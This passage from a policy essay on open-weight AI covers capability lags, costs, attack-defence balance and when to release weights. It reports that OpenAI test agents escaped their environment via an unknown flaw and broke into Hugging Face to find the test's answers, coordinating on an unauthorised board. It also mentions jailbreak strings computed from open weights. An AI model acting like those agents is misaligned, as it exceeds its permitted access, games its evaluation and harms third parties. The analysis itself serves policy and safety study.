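|---|---|---|
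| Technical non-expert | Technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

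AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack it later used to test Kimi K3. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI gave these results less weight because it had only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

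The overall estimated lag was four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models, so the evidence that the lag has narrowed is moderate.

The open-weight models were also cheaper:

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
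| One full run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: about $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

At the developers' advertised prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, though running the weights privately may cost more or less. Many attempts with a weaker model may be more useful than a single attempt with a stronger one, and a lag measured in months does not capture this.

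AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its tools for them. Refusals barely affected the results, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and complied when the request was repeated. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields.

Measurements of general ability can give quite different results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scored models on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Older releases mostly fell between these figures, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek's R1 at 130.

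The 64-day lag, which would leave defenders very little time, does not seem to apply to hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the same open-weight model performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, which puts the lag at about five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate hacking index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

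| Open-weight model | What the analysts measured | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |

The best current estimate for decisions about hacking risk is four to seven months. No comparable public data series exists for biological weapons, so applying this figure to biology would be a guess.

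### What a measured lag leaves out

Measuring the lag from public release understates how long a capability has existed. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The measured lag is five months, but the capability has existed for eight. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models. OpenAI's published loss figures include an internal model that was ahead of anything it had released, and in August OpenAI was already taking precautions over Astra, which it had not yet released.

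The extra months help only people who know about the capability. If the company warns software makers in January, they gain three months. If it says nothing, outside defenders start in April with everyone else, and anyone who steals the weights may start earlier.

An open-weight model also looks most up to date on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows until the next strong release, when it drops. An attacker who needs open weights is therefore usually further behind than the release-day figure, unless someone has improved the weights in the meantime.

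A lag in months also doesn't measure how much capability separates the models. If closed models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag covers twice as much progress. This may help explain why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a widening gap in user ratings, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, while AISI found a shrinking gap in time. In December, AISI concluded that the lag in hacking had broadly held but that openly available models had become more capable, which matters more for the public than the lag.

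Past lags are an uncertain guide to future ones because analysts can only measure a lag once it has ended. In July, AISI could say how long open-weight models had taken to match the closed models of February, but it warned that this did not predict when they would match the jump in April. If open-weight developers find a capability unusually hard to copy, its lag will be missing from the statistics until someone copies it.

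The causes of the lag can change too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a model of given ability becomes about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, the cost falls by only about 42% in six months, so a developer that catches up in that time still needs a large budget, very efficient methods or distillation from a stronger model's outputs. The lag could grow if closed developers make distillation harder, or if computing power becomes a tighter limit for Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

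The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models also depends on developers' decisions to publish. It could lengthen by a year or more, without any change in technology, if the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models, and it would fall to zero the day a frontier company published its newest weights.

### What defenders can finish in time

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its open availability. During this period, defenders can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable unrestricted model.

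In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that controls on chips, weights and safeguards cannot keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed such controls. Toner reasons that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She recommends treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society prepares for that spread.

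Toner's buffer can begin earlier than the preparation window, because people can start preparing once they can clearly forecast a capability. She thought they could already do so for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of providing such help. She thinks delaying wide availability for a while or forecasting specific capabilities sooner would lengthen the buffer. Earlier forecasting would restrict no one, but this kind of forecasting has a poor record.

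Half a year is enough for some defences. A company that runs its own online service can use a closed model to find flaws in its code, fix them and update every user at once. Organisations can turn on automatic updates, tighten access to important accounts and rehearse their response to an attack. Vetted defenders can also get early access to strong models, as they did with Mythos 5.

Other defences take much longer. A hospital may have equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates, and a power company cannot casually restart its control systems to install a patch. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could buy protective equipment within months if it acted quickly, but developing and distributing the vaccine would probably take longer than the time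 between one model release and the next.

Recent experience suggests that even ordinary patching is a strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026 that overstretched the people who respond to attacks. Lambert saw the extra effort as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

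Software makers whose code is public often publish a repair before the update reaches users, so attackers can study the repair to find the flaw while users are still exposed. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The model turned published repairs into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to get updates onto people's machines before attackers can exploit the published repairs.

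Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if several threats arrive together, if adaptation proves too hard, or if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 was a mild example of the last problem. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has little experience adapting to AI systems that escape control.

### Why one best-guess date misleads

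Nobody knows when a capability will arrive, so a developer's plans can go badly wrong if they rely on the average forecast. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how.

Suppose a developer expects people to use its weights for three years and wants to know the chance that a dangerous capability will arrive in that time. Assume a constant hazard, which means that as long as the capability has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next month stays the same. If the median forecast is *m* years, the chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). The chance that it arrives within three years is therefore

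1 − 2^(−3/*m*)

Suppose one credible group of experts gives a median estimate of one year, another credible group gives ten years, and the developer has no reason to prefer either.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|
| Median of 1 year | About 88% |
| Median of 10 years | About 19% |
| Equal weight on both | About 53% |
| Single median of 5.5 years | About 31% |

Planning around 5.5 years, the average of one and ten, cuts the estimated chance from 53% to 31%. This error arises because the risk does not rise evenly as the median gets shorter. Moving the median from ten years to 5.5 adds only about 13 percentage points, while moving it from 5.5 years to one adds about 56. A developer who treated 5.5 years as a fixed date would underestimate the risk even more, because it would conclude that the capability could not arrive while anyone was using the weights.

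Choosing a better single date only partly solves the problem. The combined forecast reaches 50% after about 2.6 years, and using that as a single median gives about the right answer for the three-year period. But it also implies only a 7% chance that the capability will take more than ten years to arrive, compared with 25% in the combined forecast. The developer would then be too pessimistic about the long run, so it needs to keep both possibilities in the calculation.

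A constant hazard is a simplification. If a capability depends on several advances that have not happened yet, its chance of arriving may be low at first and rise later. The method still works with a hazard that changes over time, as long as the developer calculates the risk under each forecast and averages those risks rather than the dates.

In the same example, the capability lag makes little difference. If open-weight models follow six months behind, a closed model has to reach the capability within two and a half years for an open-weight model to have it within three. The three-year chance is therefore about 49% for an open-weight model, compared with 53% for a closed one. With a lag of two months it would be 52%, and with ten months 46%. The two arrival forecasts put the three-year risk at 88% and 19%, so in this case the developer would gain far more from better evidence about arrival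 than from a more precise measurement of the lag.

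## Weighing the arguments for and against open weights

A forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive gives a developer some idea of how much time it has, but the developer still has to judge whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm in that time. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early, cautious answer in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought open source had brought large net benefits for most software and AI until then, but that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to release later, once society had better defences.

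Seger and colleagues also considered each benefit of openness separately and asked whether a safer form of access could provide it. This approach is sensible because arguments about open weights usually involve several claims at once, and someone can be right that openness lowers prices but wrong that it helps defenders.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on July 24, urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signers argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control, help defenders and improve safety. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after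 release and that modified versions are hard to trace. By August 2, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the company's reply three days after the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. He agreed with the signers about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases and wanted tests before release to settle the question. The two sides were therefore closer than their public quarrel suggested, and they disagreed mostly about facts.

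Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. The longer list of signers in Microsoft's version of the letter (2026) includes chipmakers and cloud companies, which sell the hardware that open models run on, and companies that publish or host the models. It also includes Uber, Spotify and other companies that would benefit from cheaper AI. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, signed too, but the letter did not commit them to publish anything. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the limits on chip sales and distillation that Amodei proposed would hold back its Chinese competitors.

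Open developers can also make a lot of money. 中财网's *Hugging Face转用中国AI模型 美国安全限制代价凸显* (2026) reports that Z.ai raised about $4 billion in July and that its shares had risen nearly ninefold since January. These financial interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence that the interested parties did not choose, though they don't show that anyone's argument is wrong.

### Attackers and defenders in software

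The letter's signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best example is an incident from earlier that month.

An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. During this analysis, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed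 on Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the attackers were several of its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals in order to measure their hacking skill. During the test, the models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

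The incident shows that safeguards on a hosted model can shut out legitimate defenders when they urgently need the model. It is weaker evidence for publishing more dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models but could still analyse the log, so Hugging Face did not need a frontier open-weight model. Vetted access could also have avoided much of the trouble. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Hugging Face could have used those models from the start if it had already been a member.

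Vetting also has limits, because small organisations may not know they should apply until someone has attacked them, and they would still have to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own computers, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes using OpenAI's Codex for a security review. Codex mapped out possible attacks but refused to go beyond a certain point, so the team finished with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The writer had also heard from several frustrated security officers. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often such refusals leave a system unprotected.

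The July letter also relies on the history of open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. Seger and colleagues explain why, using questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The questions are whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether defenders can understand and use it, how many people will help look for solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how easily they spread. For ordinary software, disclosure tends to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can find many flaws without help, and a patch usually fixes the problem completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

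The answers are less favourable for AI models. A flaw in a model's behaviour can be hard to trace and may have no complete fix. Programmers who publish open-source software expose flaws in their own program, which they can then repair, whereas a developer who publishes a model that is good at hacking gives everyone a tool for finding flaws in other people's programs. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how fast those people fix the flaws.

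So far, defenders have struggled to keep up. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that new frontier models have made finding flaws much faster, without a similar gain in fixing them. The security training company PentesterLab (2026) is more hopeful, since AI also helps maintainers understand reports and write patches, and defenders can keep improving their code every week. But it notes that attackers need less and less time to turn a published fix into a working attack, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed.

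Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term. The usual reason given is that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side, from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems under the same rules. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it also kept the system running, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. A small study can miss a real difference, so this does not prove that the two sides were equal. The researchers acknowledge that the contests also left out the long delays that hospitals and other organisations face in installing patches.

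Part of the disagreement comes from treating all attackers as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. State agencies and large criminal groups can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, so withholding a model may not delay them for long. Ordinary defenders often lack those options, and opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, have the fewest substitutes.

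Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate. If the rate is *λ* per year, the share of the group that still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Immediate release makes a difference only to that share. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and the rate for opportunistic attackers may be close to zero. These rates give the following shares:

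| Group | Without a substitute after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 79% | 39% | 6% |
| Ordinary defenders | 84% | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

On these assumptions, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries at every date, which supports the letter, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. If the three groups are equally important and the model does as much good in a defender's hands as harm in an attacker's, release adds 0.50 units of good and about 1.39 units of harm after one year. For the two to balance, defenders' use of the model would have to be worth about 2.8 times as much as assumed here. If opportunistic attackers could do nothing serious with the model, the harm would fall to 0.39 units and release would do more good than harm, before accounting for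 the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

The rates are assumed rather than measured. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and found that each was best for some combination of inputs. How often each policy was best depended heavily on the ranges Commey chose for those inputs. The model is still useful because it shows developers what to look for. A developer who thinks that serious attackers already have equivalent tools also needs to know what unskilled people could do with the weights.

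Developers have started to assess the balance between attack and defence directly, though not very thoroughly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model a "Limited" rating for hacking, meaning the model does not materially shift this balance or add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The main test was a set of 50 hacking puzzles, which measure skill at attack. A rating of the balance should also include a measure of how much the model helps defenders.

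If much more powerful AI comes soon, defenders will urgently need strong tools, but a public release would also give those tools to attackers while many systems are still unpatched. In that case, vetted access for defenders, together with the open models that already exist, looks better than a public release. If progress is slower, organisations have time to automate their updates and replace old equipment, which strengthens the argument for wide release.

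### Attackers and defenders in biology

The July letter does not mention biology, and its argument about defenders does not easily apply there. A software company can write a patch and send it to every user within days, but even if AI designs a vaccine within hours, the vaccine still has to go through trials, factories and distribution.

Amodei objects to the letter mainly because he worries that capable models could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. His example of defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, which was exceptionally fast by historical standards.

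The main disagreement is over whether "widely available materials" would be enough for an attack. Eiras and colleagues thought AI added little to this danger because attackers would struggle to get materials and equipment. If Amodei is right that ordinary supplies may be enough, controls on dangerous materials will not make up for a model that provides the expertise. AISI found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory, which suggests that the expertise is becoming easier to get but does not settle whether the supplies are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study finding that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

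Defenders also need open weights less in biology than in software. Millions of people maintain software, and no company could vet them all. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines, monitor disease or screen DNA orders, and most of them are well known. A developer could give them access to a closed model, so keeping the weights private would hinder defenders relatively little.

On short timelines, this is the strongest argument against releasing a model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. On long timelines the argument may weaken, but only if governments use the time to build defences, because otherwise the public would be about as exposed after ten years as after one.

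### Openness and safety research

Eiras and colleagues expected openness to bring more researchers into alignment work and expose failures early. They also hoped the public could use open systems to monitor closed ones for misuse. Part of the reasoning is that companies have a commercial incentive to make models more capable, while academics have paid more attention to their risks and limitations.

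Not all of this work requires weights. Seger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of safety research by the access they need:

| Research | Access needed | Whether a hosted model can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's behaviour | Sending requests and reading the answers | Often |
| Alignment | Changing the model through further training | Partly, since developers may limit the training or reveal too little about the model |
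| Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally | Reading and altering its weights and internal activity | Only if the developer provides nearly full access |

In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. The discovery can fairly be seen as both a benefit and a danger of openness. Outsiders found a serious weakness in the leading companies' products without needing anyone's permission, but attackers could use the method too, which is why Seger and colleagues cite it as a danger.

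AISI says open weights make some safety research possible, including part of the work of its own Model Transparency team. They also let evaluators run tests without depending on the developer's servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But weights are not enough for some research. Eiras and colleagues point to studies of how models memorise their training data, which relied on the developers of Pythia and Stable Diffusion publishing that data.

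It is less clear that more researchers will produce more safeguards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found that 11 cited more papers on attacks than on defences, with a ratio of 34 to one in the most extreme case. These counts somewhat overstate the imbalance, because the most lopsided surveys were about particular kinds of attack and because people have to find weaknesses before they can fix them. But the counts support Amodei's doubt that openness naturally leads to safeguards.

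Open models also give limited early warning. Because they trail the best closed models by months, new kinds of failure will often appear first inside a company. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which outsiders learned of partly because the victim was another company.

Vetted access could provide much of what researchers need, and sometimes more than weights would. After the break-in, OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found, among other things, that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The resulting analysis was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked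 Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers with only the weights could not have reconstructed what the agents did that week.

The same investigation shows the weakness of relying on a company's invitation. Six days is not long to study an attack that lasted several days, and OpenAI could redact the results. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring, but readers still have to trust that the company will invite critics next time.

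Seger and colleagues anticipated this problem. They warned that developers might choose friendly auditors or favour researchers who served their commercial interests, and that academics could be limited to studying what their permissions allowed. They proposed research interfaces with deeper access than ordinary users get, downloads for approved researchers, and an independent body to decide who receives them. They also suggested rewarding members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. An early trial by OpenAI attracted more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed anything its own testers had missed.

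If powerful AI comes soon, vetted access to closed frontier models probably matters more than open weights, because researchers most urgently need to understand those models and there is little time to train new scientists. If it comes later, open weights have more time to benefit research. Students can learn on open models, and methods they develop on weaker models may carry over to stronger ones. However, models that are not dangerous can provide much of this benefit, so it does not require developers to release the weights of their most capable models.

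### Openness and the concentration of power

Eiras and colleagues hope that open release would preserve a balance of power by giving regulators and consumers the same AI as the leading companies. They think the owner of a secret closed system would be especially hard for outsiders to restrain. The letter's signers argue more modestly that relying on a few closed models leaves important technology in the hands of a few providers and creates single points of failure.

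This concern is real, since users could do nothing when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June to comply with export controls. A government or company with worse intentions could use the same control over access to punish its critics.

But weights are only one source of power. Running a model also takes computing capacity, most of which is in the United States. If a company and a regulator have the same model but the company has 1,000 times as many chips, it can run roughly 1,000 times as many copies. The gap between them is smaller than it would be if the regulator had no model, but it is still very large.

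Seger and colleagues add that few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so those few still make the most important decisions about how such models work. Open release may even strengthen the original developer, because outsiders improve its model for free, it builds their improvements into its own products, and it can hire programmers who already know its tools.

A company that wanted to use an obedient AGI to seize power would not publish the weights, and a policy that merely allows open release would not force it to. Such a policy helps mainly by keeping other developers close behind the leader, which depends mostly on Chinese companies continuing to publish strong models.

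Authoritarian governments and criminals can also obtain open weights. Seger and colleagues describe how governments could use AI to automate surveillance and propaganda. Many governments that could not train a leading model could download one, and neither the developer nor its home government could then cut off their access.

Amodei draws a different conclusion about the most capable authoritarian states. His greatest fear is that such a government, China's in particular, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights largely irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips instead. That might work, but it would also keep the most powerful AI in the hands of a few American companies and their government, which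 will concern people who fear any concentration of power.

Openness also has political uses. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who presented the Hugging Face incident as proof of the value of China's approach to AI. A government may support open models partly to make other countries depend on its own models.

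Seger and colleagues recommend spreading control more directly, for example by letting representative groups of citizens help decide how companies develop and release AI. They also point out that people can benefit from a system without being able to run it. A drug-discovery model could also design poisons, so a laboratory could keep the model under tight control and still make the medicines available to everyone. But this spreads the benefits only if the laboratory or its government chooses to share them.

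The danger of concentrated power is probably greatest on short timelines, since a sudden lead could leave rivals and regulators no time to respond. But open weights are least dependable then, because nobody can redistribute the world's chips in a year or two, and a six-month delay could be decisive if progress were fast enough. On long timelines, competition from open models has more time to limit the leading companies' profits and influence. More countries could also build their own computing capacity, which would make access to the weights more useful to them.

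### Cost, privacy, languages and independence

The economic benefits of open weights are the least disputed part of the debate. Organisations can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. Hedlin notes that open models are often cheaper and that businesses like to adapt them and keep confidential data on their own systems. Demand for open models is strong. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, though a downloaded model is not necessarily used for serious work.

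However, users of free weights still pay for computing and staff. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing the cost of the whole job, including checking the results, at a fixed level of quality.

Suppose a company uses AI to look for flaws in its software, and checking each report takes $20 of an engineer's time. A closed model costs $10 per report and is right half the time, while an open model costs $1 per report and is right one time in ten. Finding each real flaw then costs $60 with the closed model ($30 ÷ 0.5) and $210 with the open one ($21 ÷ 0.1). The open model would be cheaper per real flaw if it were right more than 35% of the time. It could also save money as a first filter, with a stronger model or a person checking only the most promising reports.

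Privacy is a clearer advantage. Hospitals, law firms and banks can process confidential records on their own computers, as Hugging Face did with its stolen credentials. But this requires hardware, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that people who run models locally are mostly limited to small ones, which are usually weaker than closed frontier models. They can rent a larger open model from a hosting company, but then their data goes to that company. An organisation therefore cannot always have low cost, high capability and privacy together.

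The same paper argues that AI agents could give more organisations access to penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses in a system. Many cannot afford this today. This is one of the better arguments for wide access, since an organisation with no security budget gains more from a basic test than a bank does from a slightly better one.

Open models can also serve people whom large companies neglect. Eiras and colleagues argue that closed models are often too expensive for organisations in poor countries and handle local languages and customs badly. Communities can adapt open models themselves, as developers have done with Latxa for Basque and LeoLM for German, though neither example comes from a poor country. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that communities need skills and support to do this. They also say that researchers do not yet know how well further training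 can correct the original model's biases.

Independence from suppliers has become more valuable since the loss of Fable 5 in June. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version indefinitely, and no supplier can change, withdraw or reprice it. The company still depends on a developer for the next version, and if that developer is Chinese, an American or European company may have replaced one political risk with another.

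Developers also need a way to fund models they give away. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in free weights, and proposes that the US government promise to buy open models that meet performance and safety standards. Z.ai's $4 billion suggests that not every developer has this problem.

A developer should measure these benefits the same way as the risks, by what a particular release adds. If several good open models already offer privacy, low cost and independence, another one contributes only its improvements over them. A slightly better model may do little for a clinic that needs help with notes in Basque, but a lot for a company that needs an agent to work alone for hours. The ability to work alone for hours is also more useful to attackers.

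If AI advances quickly, the extra benefit of any one release will be brief, because a better model will replace it within months. Having open models available could still bring large benefits, particularly for people who would otherwise depend on a few suppliers during a period of upheaval. If AI advances slowly, each model stays useful for longer, and businesses and communities have more time to build on it.

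### How the answers depend on timelines

| Question | If powerful AI comes soon | If powerful AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Does open access help attackers or defenders more? | Probably attackers, especially in biology; vetted access can help many defenders | Closer to even in software if repairs get faster; in biology, only if governments build defences |
| Does openness speed safety research? | Somewhat, but access to closed frontier models matters more | Yes, and much of the benefit comes from less dangerous models |
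| Does openness prevent concentration of power? | The need is greatest, but chips and delays limit the effect | More likely, if computing power also spreads |
| What do users gain? | Low cost, privacy and independence, but each new model adds little for long | The same benefits, with more time to build on each model |

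## Deciding whether to release now or wait

A developer that has weighed all these arguments and still does not know whether its model is dangerous can hold back the weights for a while, test the model further and decide later. Users go without the benefits of open weights in the meantime. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely the developer is to learn something that would change its decision.

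### Why irreversible acts face a higher bar

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits and justify restricting it. In the simplest version of the problem, an owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development can't be undone, but an owner who preserves the land in the first period can still develop it in the second, knowing more about what it is worth developed or preserved.

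Many analysts overlook this advantage. They replace each uncertain future value with its average and pick the option with the highest average, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done himself. But an owner who learns the truth before choosing can pick the better option in every case, and the average of those best choices is at least as high as the best average. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of the two later options, the gain from learning first is

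E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

where E means the average over all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. This gain is the option value of waiting, and it is never negative.

Suppose publishing a model's weights next year has a 95% chance of a gain of 1 and a 5% chance of a loss of 29. The average is −0.5, so a developer that learns nothing in the meantime should keep the weights closed, which brings 0. A developer that first learns whether the model is safe would publish only if it is and would gain 0.95 on average, so the option value is 0.95.

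Arrow and Fisher called this quantity quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. Dixit and Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a firm that can build a factory now or later to the holder of a call option, who has the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the firm's option, so the factory has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as the cost of construction. The loss can be large. McDonald and Siegel calculated in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that, on reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

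An irreversible act can still be the right one, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the 1974 paper never denied this. Irreversibility makes a project less attractive, but the project should still go ahead if its remaining benefits cover its costs. According to the OECD's chapter on quasi-option value, the argument for waiting also requires uncertainty and an opportunity to learn more, so a developer that doesn't expect to know more next year gains nothing by waiting.

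### A two-period model

Suppose a model stays useful for two periods of equal length, and releasing its weights brings a benefit *b* in each. With probability *p* the model is dangerous, and releasing it in either period then causes a total harm *H*. If the developer waits one period, it can run a test that flags a dangerous model with probability *s* and never flags a safe one. It then releases the weights in the second period unless the test flagged the model.

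Releasing now brings two periods of benefit minus the expected harm:

2*b* − *pH*

A developer that waits gives up the first period's benefit. In the second period it releases the model if it is safe, or if it is dangerous and the test missed the danger. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(1 − *s*)(*b* − *H*)

Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of releasing now leaves

*b* + *psb* − *psH*

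The single *b* is the first period's benefit, which the developer certainly loses by waiting. The term *psb* is the second period's benefit from a dangerous model that the test would have stopped, since even a dangerous model has good uses. The term *psH* is the harm the test would have prevented. Releasing now is therefore better than waiting when

*H*/*b* < (1 + *ps*)/(*ps*)

If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the test is perfect, the threshold is 21, so the developer should release now only if the possible harm is less than 21 times one period's benefit. Waiting always gives up one period's benefit and prevents the harm one time in 20, so the harm has to be about 20 times the benefit for the two to balance. The threshold is 21 rather than 20 because stopping a dangerous model also gives up that model's benefit in the second period.

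If the test detects only half of dangerous models, waiting prevents the harm one time in 40 and the threshold rises to 41. A worse test therefore strengthens the case for releasing now, even though the model is no safer, because the developer gains less from the delay. When *s* is zero, waiting loses one period's benefit without preventing any harm.

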